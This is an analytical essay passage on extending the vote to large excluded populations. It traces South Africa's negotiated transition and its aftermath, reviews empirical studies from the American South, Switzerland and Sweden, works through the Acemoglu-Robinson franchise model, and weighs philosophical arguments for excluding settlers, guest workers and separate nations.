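On 17 March 1992, De Klerk asked white voters whether to continue his reforms, after his National Party lost a by-election to the Conservative Party, which opposed the talks. Turnout was 85%, with 1,924,186 people (68.7%) voting Yes and 875,619 voting No. Pietersburg, in the north, was the only one of the 15 voting regions where a majority voted No.

White voters agreed to negotiate away their monopoly on power, but they did not vote for majority rule. The referendum question was about continuing reforms aimed at a negotiated constitution, and the National Party was still promising power-sharing. A Yes voter could reasonably have expected whites to keep a veto. De Klerk never put the finished constitution to white voters, so nobody knows whether two thirds of them would have accepted it.

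### The veto that the National Party lost

By 1991 the National Party no longer defined political groups by race. In *Constitutional Rule in a Participatory Democracy* (1991), its leaders proposed to protect minorities through political parties instead. *The Executive in a South African Constitution*, a paper from the negotiating period, says that one of the party's main concerns was keeping its control over executive decisions.

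| | What the party proposed in 1991 | What the 1993 interim constitution provided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head of government | The leaders of the three largest parties, deciding by consensus, with a chair that could rotate yearly | One president, plus deputy presidents from the larger parties |
| Cabinet | Ministers chosen by consensus among those leaders | Posts in proportion to seats, with no veto |
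| Second house | Equal seats for every party with significant support in a region | A Senate elected by the provincial legislatures in proportion to party strength |
| Minority interests | Special majorities in the second house | No general minority veto |
| Civil servants | Career security | Existing officials kept their jobs, subject to later law |
| Duration | No time limit | Compulsory coalition for up to five years |

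Under the 1991 plan, the 1994 election would have made Nelson Mandela of the ANC, de Klerk, and Mangosuthu Buthelezi of the Inkatha Freedom Party joint presidents. Either de Klerk or Buthelezi could have blocked any decision, although their parties together won only 31% of the vote. A party with 80% of a region's vote would have held only a third of the region's seats in the second house if three parties had qualified for seats.

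The first round of formal talks, the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA), broke down in May 1992 over the size of the majority needed to adopt a constitution. The government wanted 75% for important parts of it. The ANC had offered 70%, and 75% for the bill of rights. According to South African History Online, the ANC withdrew this offer on 26 May and turned to mass action. Killings at Boipatong in June and at Bisho in September showed both sides that a longer deadlock might bring more violence. On 26 September, de Klerk and Mandela agreed that an elected assembly would write the constitution, and negotiators later set the threshold at two thirds.

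The choice of threshold for approving the new constitution mattered a great deal. After the 1994 election, the National Party and Inkatha together held 147 of the 490 seats in the constitution-writing assembly. That was enough to block a text that needed 75% of the votes, but 17 seats too few to block one that needed two thirds.

### Slovo's sunset clauses

The compromise on power-sharing came from an unlikely source, Joe Slovo, a leading communist and one of the ANC's chief negotiators. *Negotiations* (Slovo 1992), an article in the journal African Communist, opened the debate by proposing a compulsory coalition for a fixed number of years, protection for the jobs and pensions of existing officials, and amnesties where necessary. People called these "sunset clauses" because the power-sharing would expire.

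Slovo told The Independent that neither side had won the struggle for power, so neither could expect the other to surrender at the negotiating table. He judged a compromise by whether it would permanently block progress towards a non-racial democracy. We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* also gives a practical reason for his willingness to compromise. The ANC had no civil service of its own ready to take over, and Slovo thought it better to work with the mostly white Afrikaner bureaucracy than to have its officials sabotage the new government.

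Some ANC members called Slovo's proposal monstrous. Pallo Jordan, a senior ANC leader quoted in Green Left's *Winning democracy in South Africa*, said that keeping the old police, army and civil service would mean the ANC "building its own funeral pyre". He called the people in these institutions fifth columnists, as white opponents of the homelands had once called African workers. The ANC's leadership still adopted a version of the proposal in November 1992.

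The interim constitution, the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, Act 200 of 1993* (1993), let any party with at least 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly (20%) name a deputy president. If fewer than two parties reached 80 seats, the two largest could each name one, so the second-largest party was guaranteed a deputy president however few seats it won. Any party with at least 20 seats (5%) was entitled to a proportional share of the cabinet.

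To allocate cabinet posts, officials divided the participating parties' total seats by the number of ministries plus one. In 1994 the ANC had 252 seats, the National Party 82 and Inkatha 43, or 377 in all. With 27 ministries, a party received one post for every 377 ÷ 28, or about 13.5, seats it held. This gave the ANC 18 ministers, the National Party six and Inkatha three.

These posts gave minority parties a voice and some administrative power, but the text gave no party a veto over the majority. The president decided which ministries each party received if consultation failed to produce agreement. The cabinet had to consider both the "consensus-seeking spirit" of a unity government and the need for effective government.

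The interim constitution set no expiry date for other guarantees. Parties won seats in proportion to their votes, so a small party could enter parliament without winning a district. The constitution also protected property rights, and the state could expropriate property only for public purposes and with compensation. A court setting the amount had to weigh market value alongside other factors, including how the owner had acquired the property.

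### Thirty-four principles and a court

The two sides still had to settle who would write the permanent constitution. The ANC said only elected representatives had the right to write it. The government feared that an elected body with an ANC majority would ignore minorities. The Constitutional Court later described one side of this dispute as those who "feared engulfment by a black majority".

The negotiators agreed on 34 principles before the election, let the elected assembly write the final constitution, and required the new Constitutional Court to certify that every provision complied with the principles. The principles required equal suffrage, independent courts, enforceable rights, special majorities for amendments and, in general, proportional representation. They also protected an independent central bank and public servants' pensions, and kept the coalition government in place until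 April 1999.

Most of these rules could appear in any democratic constitution. One principle called for minority parties to take part in lawmaking, but only "in a manner consistent with democracy". The last principle allowed, but did not require, the creation of a territory for a cultural community, which some Afrikaners wanted.

The assembly adopted its text on 8 May 1996 with about 86% of its members in favour. The National Party voted for it and then objected to parts of it in court, as did four other parties and 84 private groups and individuals. On 6 September the judges refused to certify the text, though they found that most of it complied.

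They gave several reasons:

- The procedure for amending the constitution was too weak, and nothing gave the bill of rights the special protection that the principles required.
- The text shielded ordinary statutes from constitutional review.
- It did not adequately secure the independence of the Public Protector (an ombudsman), the Auditor-General and the Public Service Commission.
- Individual employers had no right to bargain collectively.
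- The rules for local government were incomplete.
- The provinces had substantially less power than under the interim constitution.

The last point required the most judgment. The principles did not set a level of provincial power, so the judges compared the two constitutions function by function. The provinces had lost operational control of the police and some powers over higher education, local government and traditional leaders. The judges considered these losses substantial only in combination with new rules that made it easier for national laws to override provincial ones.

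The judges rejected objections to the property clause from farmers and business groups, who wanted an explicit right to acquire property and compensation at market value. The judges surveyed foreign constitutions and treaties and found too many different formulas to call any of them universal, which was the standard in the principles. White owners therefore kept a constitutional right to compensation, but not to the full market price.

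The assembly passed an amended text on 11 October, and the court certified it in December. Provincial powers were still smaller than before, but not substantially, according to LawLibrary's summary of the ruling. After certification, the court could never reconsider whether the constitution complied with the 34 principles, so minorities had to rely on the constitution's own amendment rules. A change to the bill of rights needs two thirds of the National Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces in the second chamber.

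### Who governed afterwards

*The South African Elections of 1994* (Southall, 1994) called the first election the peaceful end of a struggle that many had feared would finish in a bloodbath. Still, the Truth and Reconciliation Commission reported about 14,000 deaths in political violence between mid-1990 and the election. But the white right did not start a civil war, and most of its supporters who voted chose parties that accepted the new parliament.

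White voters were right to expect an ANC government. The table gives the official results. The Democratic Party, a small liberal party under apartheid, became the Democratic Alliance (DA) in 2000.

| Election | ANC vote | ANC seats (of 400) | National Party vote | Democratic Party or DA vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | 62.7% | 252 | 20.4% | 1.7% |
| 1999 | 66.4% | 266 | 6.9% | 9.6% |
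| 2004 | 69.7% | 279 | 1.7% | 12.4% |
| 2009 | 65.9% | 264 | – | 16.7% |
| 2014 | 62.2% | 249 | – | 22.2% |
| 2019 | 57.5% | 230 | – | 20.8% |
| 2024 | 40.2% | 159 | – | 21.8% |

For thirty years the newly enfranchised majority kept in office a party that few whites voted for. This fits the definition of swamping, although people did not vote strictly along racial lines. The National Party won the Western Cape in 1994 with the help of Coloured voters, whose parents it had removed from the common voters' roll in 1956.

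De Klerk announced on 9 May 1996 that the National Party would leave the coalition it had bargained for, giving up almost three years of guaranteed cabinet seats. The day before, the assembly had adopted a constitution that did not require a coalition after 1999. *The pitfalls of power sharing in a new democracy* (2020) uses the party's experience to show that a smaller party can lose votes by joining a coalition. The National Party had to share responsibility for ANC policies it could not block, while the Democratic Party attracted many of the National Party's white supporters by opposing the government outright. By 2005 the National Party had dissolved, and its last leader had joined the ANC.

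Bogaards (2003), in *Power-Sharing in Südafrika*, found the ANC even less willing to share power among groups inside the party than with other parties, and thought cultural minorities might remain politically marginal for a long time. They stayed out of national power for two more decades. But when the ANC lost its majority in 2024, it formed a coalition that included the DA, Inkatha and the Freedom Front Plus, a mainly Afrikaner party, though the constitution did not require it to.

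The ANC's decline continued in the local elections of November 2026, when it won 30.76% of the vote, against 24.64% for the DA and 9.76% for former president Jacob Zuma's MK party (Xinhua, *South Africa's ANC remains largest party despite vote decline*, 2026). The DA came first in five of the eight largest cities, including Johannesburg. Steyn's *South Africa* (2026) counted 54 councils under ANC control, down from 122 after the 2021 elections. Voters blamed the party for water and electricity shortages, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's ANC Hit by Worst-Ever Performance in Local Elections* (2026).

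The DA can't have won that many votes from whites alone. South Africa has about 3.6 million white adults, assuming that a fifth of the 4.5 million whites in the 2022 census were under 18. If 70% of them had voted, all for the DA, they would have made up about 17% of the 14.9 million voters. The rest of the DA's support, and probably a good deal more, came from people whom apartheid had disenfranchised.

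### Land, wealth and income

The feared seizure of white property did not happen. In 1994 the ANC promised to redistribute 30% of farmland within five years, but by the late 2010s state programmes had transferred less than 10%. A government land audit in 2017 found that whites owned 72% of the farmland held by individuals, and Africans 4%. Companies and trusts held more than half of all farmland, and the audit could not classify their owners by race.

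Wealth also remained concentrated. In the World Bank Economic Review, the economists Aroop Chatterjee, Léo Czajka and Amory Gethin combined tax records, household surveys and national accounts, and estimated that the richest tenth of adults owned 86% of personal wealth. They found no sign that inequality had fallen since apartheid. The richest tenth now includes many Black people, so the figure does not measure white wealth directly.

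Income gaps between racial groups have narrowed somewhat. In Statistics South Africa's surveys, the average income of white-headed households was 7.4 times that of African-headed ones in 2005–06 and 4.7 times in 2022–23 (R676,375 against R143,632). Adjusted for inflation, white household income stayed roughly level, so the gap narrowed mainly because African incomes rose. Some whites did suffer losses that these averages don't show, since apartheid had reserved many public jobs for them and later laws required employers to favour Black applicants.

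Official population estimates imply that about 300,000 more whites left than arrived between 1985 and 2000, and roughly 100,000 more in each of the next four five-year periods. But some of those who left before 2000 did so under white rule, and emigrants had many motives, including crime and better pay abroad. The census counted 4.4 million whites in 1996 and 4.5 million in 2022. Their share of the population fell from 10.9% to 7.3%, mainly because other groups grew.

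### How much the guarantees explain

The cabinet guarantees probably helped to secure agreement and keep officials and soldiers at their posts in the first years. But the guarantees had expired by 1999, so they can't explain why whites kept most of their property after that. White control of the army and the bureaucracy can't explain it either. That control gave the National Party bargaining power in 1993, but the ANC gradually took over both institutions.

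Proportional representation had a more lasting effect. Under a district system like the old one, the ANC's 63% of the vote in 1994 would probably have given it more than two thirds of the seats, enough to write the constitution alone. Instead, it held 312 seats in the constitution-writing assembly, short of the 327 it needed to do so. But the ANC had also favoured proportional representation, so this was hardly a concession to whites.

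The property clause gave owners some protection, but ANC policy seems to have mattered more. From 2004 to 2009 the party had over two thirds of the National Assembly and majorities in seven provincial legislatures, so it could have amended the clause without any other party's help, but it didn't try. For years it also bought land from willing sellers at market prices, although the constitution allowed it to expropriate land for less. In 2017 a panel appointed by parliament's leaders and chaired by former president Kgalema Motlanthe concluded that compensation had not been the most serious obstacle to land reform. It put more blame on corruption, weak political will and a lack of capacity.

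Economic dependence helps explain that caution. The new government inherited heavy debts and needed investors, many of whom could move their money abroad. White farmers produced most of the country's commercial food crops, and white professionals could emigrate. In 1996 the ANC adopted a programme of budget restraint and freer trade that its trade union allies opposed. Under these pressures, the government might well have left most property alone even without a property clause.

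In December 2021 the ANC tried to amend the constitution's property clause to allow expropriation without compensation. The amendment won 204 votes to 145, 63 short of the required two thirds. White voters' representatives could not have blocked it alone, because the ANC and the Economic Freedom Fighters, a radical party that had split from the ANC, together had enough seats to pass an amendment. The Fighters voted against this one because they wanted the state to take custody of all land.

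In January 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa signed an ordinary law that allows expropriation without payment in limited cases, if that is just and equitable. The law needed only a simple majority, so its opponents must rely on the courts to decide whether it violates the property clause.

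## Measured effects of group size and enfranchisement

Researchers have compared counties and towns within a single country to learn whether larger excluded groups meet more resistance, and what effect their votes have once they are enfranchised. Comparing a handful of countries can't answer these questions, because the countries differ in too many other ways. Much of this work concerns the American South, where Black residents were once a majority in some states and many counties. Studies of Switzerland and Sweden cover smaller groups of foreigners.

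### Mississippi and the majority-Black counties

In 1890 about 58% of Mississippi's people were Black. Black men had voted there since the late 1860s, but white Democrats had regained power in 1875 through violence and fraud. In 1890 they called a convention to secure their power by law through a new constitution. All but one of the 134 delegates were white, and the convention put the constitution into effect without a popular vote.

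The Fifteenth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution barred states from denying the vote because of race, so Mississippi's voting rules did not mention race. A voter had to have lived in the state for two years and paid a $2 poll tax. From 1892 he also had to read a section of the state constitution, or explain it when an official read it aloud. By then fewer than 9,000 of roughly 147,000 Black men of voting age were registered.

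The Cape's property test had also removed some white voters. Mississippi's officials could avoid this because they decided whose explanation was good enough, so they could pass an illiterate white man and fail a Black graduate. Cascio and Washington (2012) report in *Valuing the Vote* that of 33 Black complainants heard by a federal commission in Alabama in 1958, 26 had finished high school, and ten of those had college degrees. Seven southern states adopted literacy tests, and all kept them until 1965.

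In *Southern Politics in State and Nation* (1949), the classic account of how group size mattered, the political scientist V. O. Key argued that whites in heavily Black counties had the deepest stake in white supremacy and led the rest of the white South in defending it. If Black residents had voted there, they could have chosen the sheriff and the school board. Key relied largely on county election returns. In 1928 the Democrats nominated Al Smith, a Catholic who opposed Prohibition, and many whites in mostly white counties voted Republican. Whites in heavily Black counties largely stayed with the Democrats, the party of white rule.

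*Social and Economic Factors and Negro Voter Registration in the South* (Matthews and Prothro, 1963) found a correlation of −0.46 between a county's Black population share and the percentage of its Black adults who were registered, across the counties of eleven states. Population share alone therefore accounted for about a fifth of the variation in registration. *Statistics of Nonvoting* lists thirteen majority-Black counties in four states with no registered Black voters. *Status of the Right to Vote* reports that 27% of nonwhite adults were registered across the eight states where a federal commission still found racial barriers in 1961.

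Registration is better evidence than total turnout of whether exclusion was stricter in counties where Black residents were a larger share of the population. Total turnout would fall as that share rose even if exclusion were uniform. Cascio and Washington found that in the literacy-test states in 1952, turnout was about 1% lower for each additional percentage point in a county's Black population share. If no Black resident could vote anywhere and white turnout never varied, total turnout would fall by about 1.4% per point in a county that was 29% Black, the average for those states in 1960.

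Other factors could explain part of the link between group size and registration. Heavily Black counties were often old plantation districts, where Black residents were poorer, had less schooling and often rented land from whites who could evict them for trying to register. Local culture also mattered. In Louisiana, 30% of potential Black voters and 73% of whites were registered in 1956, but *Negro Registration in Louisiana* (Fenton and Vines, 1957) found much higher Black registration in the French Catholic parishes than in the Protestant ones. Party interest was another motive for excluding Black voters, since most had supported the Republicans, though historians disagree about how much it mattered.

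The Black share of a state's population did not determine whether the state adopted a literacy test. North Carolina, which was about 35% Black in 1890, adopted one, but Florida, at about 42%, restricted voting by other means.

### Swiss citizens deciding on foreign voters

In the Swiss canton of Grisons, a new constitution allowed existing voters in each of 208 municipalities to give foreigners the local vote from 2004. About 30% of the municipalities had done so by 2017. Stutzer and Slotwinski (2020), in *Power Sharing at the Local Level*, found that a municipality with a foreign population share 10 percentage points higher was about 9 percentage points less likely to enfranchise foreigners.

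The study also covers two referendums in the canton of Zurich, in 1993 and 2013, on letting municipalities make the same choice. Where the foreign share had grown by 10 percentage points, support fell by 3.5 points. The Zurich comparison follows the same places over time, so lasting differences between them cannot explain the result. Such differences could explain the Grisons result, because foreigners may have settled in municipalities that were already more or less welcoming.

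One finding suggests that citizens were worried about losing power and not simply about living near foreigners. Seasonal workers would not have gained a vote, and municipalities where their share was 10 percentage points higher were about 18 points more likely to enfranchise resident foreigners. Other results fit a fear of diluted votes less well. One extra voter matters more in a small municipality, yet small municipalities were no more reluctant than large ones. The foreigners' social and economic position also made no clear difference, which counts against a simple fear of higher welfare bills.

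*Conditional Enfranchisement* reports two American survey experiments in which voters became more favourable to non-citizen voting when they expected the newcomers to support their own party, and opposed it when they expected them to support the other. Resistance to enfranchisement seems to grow with the size of the excluded group, but size probably matters most when existing voters expect the newcomers to vote against them.

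### State money after the Voting Rights Act

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished the southern literacy tests and allowed the federal government to register voters directly. Between 1964 and 1968, average Black registration rose from 33.8% to 56.5% in the states that had used the tests, and from 60% to 71.4% in the other southern states. In Mississippi, it rose from under 8% to over 50% by 1967, according to NBER's *Valuing the Vote* (2012), a summary of Cascio and Washington's research.

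Cascio and Washington asked whether state governments then sent more money to places with many Black residents. They studied transfers from states to local governments, nearly three quarters of which paid for education. Such money might have shifted toward Black areas anyway during the civil rights era, so they combined three comparisons:

- the years before the Act with the years after it;
- counties with larger Black populations with counties with smaller ones;
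- the seven literacy-test states with Arkansas, Florida, Tennessee and Texas, which had no such test in 1965.

Over about twenty years, transfers per person grew 0.43% more in the literacy-test states than in the other four states for each percentage point of Black population, or 12.4% more at the average Black share. Turnout showed a similar pattern, and each 1% rise in turnout due to the end of the tests brought about 0.94% more state money. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) reports that a later version of the study put the gain at 0.57% per point, or 16.4% on average.

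The new voters achieved this without being a majority of any state's electorate, and with few Black legislators and no Black governors. White politicians began to compete for their support. George Wallace, who had promised segregation "forever" when he became governor of Alabama in 1963, said at his 1971 inauguration that the state belonged to Black and white people alike. A governor can build a coalition by paying for schools and roads in several communities at once, but can't satisfy everyone in this way on a question where one side must lose.

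Average transfers in the literacy-test states rose from $356 to $763 per person after inflation, so counties with few Black residents probably got smaller increases rather than cuts.

The evidence on transfers is weaker than the evidence on turnout. Only two observations predate the Act, and in the year-by-year results the gap between the two groups of states is statistically significant only in 1977. The effect also loses significance if counties are not weighted by population. Cascio and Washington defend the weighting because they want to measure the effect on the average person. Their results held after controlling for school desegregation, Black political organisation and redistricting, but with only eleven states, some other change particular to the seven could still have contributed.

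Black voters gained public office more slowly than they gained money. In 1976, the Black share of elected offices (most of them local) in the former literacy-test states was only about 15% of the Black share of the population. *Race, Representation and Local Governments in the US South* compared counties with different exposure to federal enforcement and found that enforcement increased Black officeholding, especially on the commissions that control county budgets. The main difficulty with this comparison is that counties that attracted federal attention may already have had stronger Black organisations.

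In a few places the old electorate did lose control. In Greene County, Alabama, where about three quarters of residents were Black, Black candidates won majorities on the county commission and the school board in 1969. White residents lost local power, much as Key's argument implied they would, but state and federal law still limited what the new officials could do to them.

### Foreign voters in Sweden

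In 1975 Sweden's parliament voted unanimously to let foreigners with three years' residence vote in local elections. More than 210,000 people, 3.5% of the electorate, gained the vote. Their share ranged from 0.17% to 14.69% across municipalities, so researchers could compare places that the law affected very differently.

*Inclusion and Public Policy* (Vernby 2013) reports that spending on education and on social and family services rose substantially where non-citizens made up more than a negligible share of the electorate. But immigrants did not settle at random, and places that attracted young foreign families might have needed more schools and childcare even if non-citizens had not gained the vote.

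Iturbe-Ormaetxe, Sánchez-Pagés and Solano-García (2023), in *The redistributive effects of enfranchising non-citizens*, studied local income tax and whether foreigners could have changed who won elections. Foreigners made up enough of the voters in 1976 to reverse the 1973 result in 56 municipalities, but not in 220 others. In Ale, one of the 56, the left had won by 2.2 points in 1973, and foreigners were 6.47% of voters in 1976. In Arvidsjaur, one of the 220, the left had won by 35.8 points, and foreigners were 0.32% of voters.

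The average local tax rate nationwide rose from 14.6% to 15.7% after the 1976 election. In municipalities like Ale, each additional percentage point in the foreign share of voters was associated with a further rise of 0.06 to 0.08 percentage points in the tax rate. In the other municipalities, the foreign share of voters made no measurable difference.

Taxes in the closely contested places may have been diverging before any foreigner voted. Between 1974 and 1975, the estimated relation there was about 40% to 60% as large as the later one, although it was only weakly significant in two of the four calculations and not significant in the others. The reform probably raised taxes, but by less than the headline estimate if this trend would have continued without the reform.

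Foreigners' votes did not bring the left to power in Sweden. Its share of the local vote fell from 47.3% to 46.9%, which suggests that existing parties adjusted their policies to win the new votes. These foreigners had the same employment rate as Swedes and a median labour income 93.3% as high. Estimates in *Granting immigrants the right to vote in national elections* suggest that non-citizens' turnout could rise by 10 to 20 percentage points if they could vote nationally.

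None of these studies measures what happens when a national majority gets the vote all at once. Sweden's foreigners were a small minority everywhere. By 1960 migration had reduced the Black share of even Mississippi's population to about 42%, and courts and registration drives had already enlarged the southern Black electorate before the Act. Applying the Swedish estimate to a town where 70% of voters were new would be guesswork. South Africa did enfranchise a majority at once, but no comparable country shows what would have happened otherwise.

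### A model of giving a majority the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that a wealthy minority may give poor people the vote to prevent a revolution, even though they could then outvote and tax it. A promise to share wealth may be too weak to prevent one, because the elite can withdraw its help once the danger passes. Poor people who can vote can keep that help coming.

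In the model, a share *p* of the population is poor, and *p* is more than half. Each poor person earns *y*, and average income is *Y*. The state can tax everyone at a rate of up to *t* and divide the money equally. Above that rate, people switch to production that it cannot tax. The most a poor person can gain from redistribution in a year is therefore

*G* = *t*(*Y* − *y*).

In any year, there is a probability *q* that poor people are able to revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but only a share *s* of the country's wealth survives. The poor divide it among themselves, and the elite gets nothing. *β* is the weight that people give to next year's income compared with this year's.

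Suppose 80% of people are poor and earn 50 each, while the rest earn 300, so average income is 100. If *t* is 40%, then *G* is 20. Suppose also that 52% of wealth survives a revolution and *β* is 0.9. The table shows each future as an average yearly income, with later years given less weight.

| What happens when revolt threatens | Average yearly income of a poor person | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
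| The elite gives nothing and nobody revolts | *y* | 50 |
| The elite pays the maximum transfer, but only in years of danger | *y* + *G*(1 − *β* + *βq*) | 52 + 18*q* |
| The poor revolt | *sY*/*p* | 65 |
| The elite extends the vote | *y* + *G* | 70 |

If danger arises in one year out of ten, the promise of transfers is worth 53.8. Revolt is worth 65, so the poor would reject the promise. They would accept the vote, which is worth 70. Each member of the elite would then keep 220 instead of 300, which is still much better than losing everything. In general, the elite faces this choice when

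*y* + *G*(1 − *β* + *βq*) < *sY*/*p* < *y* + *G*.

A frequent threat of revolt makes it less necessary to give the poor the vote. If revolt is possible in more than about 72% of years, the poor can count on regular transfers and have no reason to revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state in the nineteenth century but not full democracy.

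Acemoglu and Robinson (2018), in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?*, corrected their earlier paper, whose threshold was too simple. People who expect to get the vote at the next threat may accept a transfer now, which gives the elite a reason to delay. In the example, this problem arises when the chance of revolt is between about 21% and 72% a year.

The model implies that the vote is valuable as a concession because it lets the excluded group outvote the elite. A group that would remain a minority could not stop the elite from withdrawing transfers later, so enfranchising it would not prevent a revolt. This is almost the opposite of the Swiss and southern findings, in which larger groups met more resistance. Both can be true if elites resist large groups for as long as they safely can, then give way when force and temporary transfers stop working.

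A larger majority is not necessarily more rebellious. If 90% of people in the example were poor, average income would fall to 75 and a revolution would leave each poor person with only about 43, less than they already had. But this assumes the revolution would be equally destructive, and a larger majority might win more quickly and destroy less.

### Where the evidence fits badly

Acemoglu and Robinson's main evidence comes from nineteenth-century Europe. Britain widened its electorate in 1832, 1867 and 1884, each time after unrest. The Gini coefficient, which is zero when all incomes are equal and one when a single person has all the income, rose in England and Wales from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. Industrialisation and schooling were also changing incomes, so the timing alone does not show that wider voting rights caused the fall. Acemoglu and Robinson also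 cite statements by Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the 1832 reform, as evidence that he was responding to a threat of rebellion. Osborne (2024) argues that they misread those statements.

*Workers of the World, Unite!* supports these findings with a broader test, covering European countries from 1820 to 1938. It uses revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure the threat of revolution at home. Suffrage reforms tended to follow such events. The weakness of this measure is that revolutions abroad spread democratic ideas as well as fear, and either could lead to reform.

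The American South fits much less well, and Acemoglu and Robinson call the US evidence "more mixed". They assume that nobody can take the vote back once the elite has granted it, but Mississippi's white minority did so after federal troops had left and Black voters could no longer protect themselves. Extending the vote is a credible promise only if the new voters, or someone acting for them, can defend it.

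Congress, not southern elites, restored the vote in 1965, after years of protest and over the resistance of many southern officials. Sweden's parties enfranchised foreigners without facing a threat of revolution. The model also treats the poor as a perfectly cohesive bloc that cares only about income, whereas Black South Africans wanted equal citizenship as well as money. By 1990 their revolt had lasted for years. Under the model, this should have made promised transfers more believable, but the ANC would not accept transfers in place of the vote.

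The prediction about redistribution is doubtful too. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) found that democracy does not uniformly reduce after-tax inequality. Inequality tends to rise after democratisation where land ownership is very unequal, or where the middle class is not much richer than the poor. South Africa had very unequal land ownership in 1994, and its new majority left most private wealth with its existing owners.

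## Arguments for excluding a larger population, and the replies

Governments have defended exclusion by citing both the number of people who would join the electorate and how those people had arrived, what they had agreed to or which state they supported. Politicians often gave both kinds of reason, as Verwoerd did in South Africa and Estonia's leaders did in the early 1990s. To tell the two apart, we can ask whether a reason would still apply if the excluded group made up only 1% of residents. A reason based on origin, consent or loyalty should still apply, but one based on numbers should not.

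### A people's right to govern itself

Song and Miller both argue that the boundaries of an electorate should protect the conditions that democracy needs. These include roughly equal opportunities for citizens to influence decisions, and some solidarity, meaning that citizens care about one another's interests as well as their own. Song says that without solidarity, richer citizens have little reason to support programmes that help only poorer ones. Miller adds that solidarity makes people more willing to obey laws they dislike.

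These ideas can support an argument for exclusion. Democracy depends on solidarity, and a large, sudden intake of voters with another language and other loyalties would destroy that solidarity. Citizens may protect the conditions of their own democracy, so they may refuse the newcomers or at least make them wait.

Theorists disagree about whether the newcomers would destroy solidarity. According to Miller, some think that almost any group can develop it by governing itself over time, while others think people need a shared culture first. If governing together creates solidarity, exclusion prevents it from forming. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), compared people without votes to the audience in a courtroom, where the lawyers address the jury and nobody needs to persuade the audience.

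Excluding a larger population also raises the question of whose democracy it is. Arash Abizadeh's *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012) objects that nationalist and democratic theories both justify power as a people's rule over itself, so both presuppose the people they are supposed to define. Rodin's *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?* (2025) replies that a democracy has to be legitimate only to its own citizens. This avoids the circularity, but it would let a government choose whom it answers to by taking citizenship away from everyone else, as South Africa tried to do under apartheid.

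In a passage that Song quotes, the economist Joseph Schumpeter would let every people define itself, even by race or sex, and still call the result democratic. Robert Dahl replied that, by that standard, Britain would have been a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote.

Song concludes that the electorate should match the state's territory, because the state secures people's rights there and trust develops around its institutions. She adds that giving resident non-citizens the vote would have to be consistent with political equality for existing citizens. But political equality entitles citizens only to as much influence as anyone else, and does not guarantee that they will stay in the majority.

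Walzer thought a community could largely decide which immigrants to admit, but had to offer citizenship to everyone it did admit, subject only to conditions of time and qualification. By this reasoning, a country that fears being outnumbered should admit fewer people.

### Settlement under occupation

Walzer was writing about residents who had a right to be where they were. His rule does not obviously cover the Soviet-era settlers in Latvia and Estonia, because those countries never chose to admit them.

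The argument from occupation has three premises. The Soviet annexation was unlawful, an occupying power may not move its own civilians into the territory it holds, and an unlawful act should not create rights against its victims. If all three are true, the settlers had no automatic claim to citizenship of the restored states.

Article 49 of the Fourth Geneva Convention (1949) supports the second premise. It forbids an occupying power to deport or transfer parts of its own civilian population into occupied territory. In a 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, the International Court of Justice said that this ban covers organising or encouraging such movement as well as forcing it. The Convention also applies to occupations that meet no armed resistance, which matters because the Baltic states did not fight in 1940. But the Soviet Union ratified it only in 1954, after many of the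 settlers had arrived.

The main difficulty is that article 49 places a duty on the occupying state but does not settle the rights of the people it moves. An engineer who took a job in Narva in 1960 may not have known that his government was breaking a treaty. Even if his part in the settlement was a good reason to make him apply for citizenship, his daughter, born there in 1965, had no part in it.

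Supporters of exclusion can reply that if the settlers' families voted immediately, the occupier would have permanently changed who governs the country. That worry is reasonable, but Soviet planners in the 1950s were not counting on settlers' votes in a free election in 1992, so withholding the vote could hardly have deterred them. The restored governments also let most of the settlers stay, which made it hard to treat their presence as unlawful.

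### The temporary worker's consent

Gulf governments chose to admit their foreign workers, so the case for excluding them relies on consent. The workers came voluntarily and knew roughly what to expect. They are citizens of another country and can go home. On this view, a state needs the continuing consent of its permanent residents but not of temporary ones.

Walzer rejected this argument when discussing the European guest workers of the early 1970s. He thought agreeing to a contract once could justify a market exchange but not political power, because a government can keep changing the rules. For example, a private-sector worker who arrived in Kuwait in early 2025 had not agreed to the exit permission rule that took effect that July.

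He also thought that people who needed the work were only formally free to leave. He compared a country with guest workers to a family with live-in servants, and called its citizens tyrants. In his view, the lack of political rights helped keep the workers' labour cheap, since people who could vote and organise would have demanded better pay and conditions.

Some philosophers defend guest-worker programmes by arguing that citizens owe one another more than they owe foreigners. A state that had to treat every worker as a future citizen would admit fewer workers, and those it turned away might be worse off than guest workers. This argument has some force in Qatar, where citizens would lose most of their state benefits under equal sharing. In *Guest Workers*, Wellman describes the issue as a conditional duty to admit guest workers as full citizens. A state may have no duty to admit a worker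 but still owe citizenship to one it has admitted, just as a company that need not hire anyone must pay the people it does hire.

Walzer's charge of tyranny fits the Gulf less well than it fits a democracy. Following the Greek orator Isocrates, he said that in an oligarchy even the citizens are really resident aliens. Qatari citizens no longer elect anyone to their national council, so giving foreign workers equal political rights would give them little power. Secure residence would probably help them more. Walzer also accepted an alternative to the vote, in which the workers' home countries would negotiate a treaty listing the workers' rights and revise it periodically.

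The argument from consent is strongest for short stays. It is weaker for a worker who has renewed the same permit for twenty years, and it cannot justify excluding a child born in Kuwait, who never agreed to the terms. Walzer made the same point about ancient Athens, where resident foreigners called metics worked and helped defend the city but could not vote. Even if the first generation had accepted those terms, he wrote, no contract could justify imposing them on their children.

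### Separate nationhood

South Africa's apartheid ministers argued that the country contained several nations, that each had a right to govern itself on its own land, and that people needed a vote only in their own nation. These premises are not always absurd. Miller sees a case for new boundaries where a society is too polarised for its members to live together as political equals. Walzer thought that a community too divided to share citizenship must also divide its territory.

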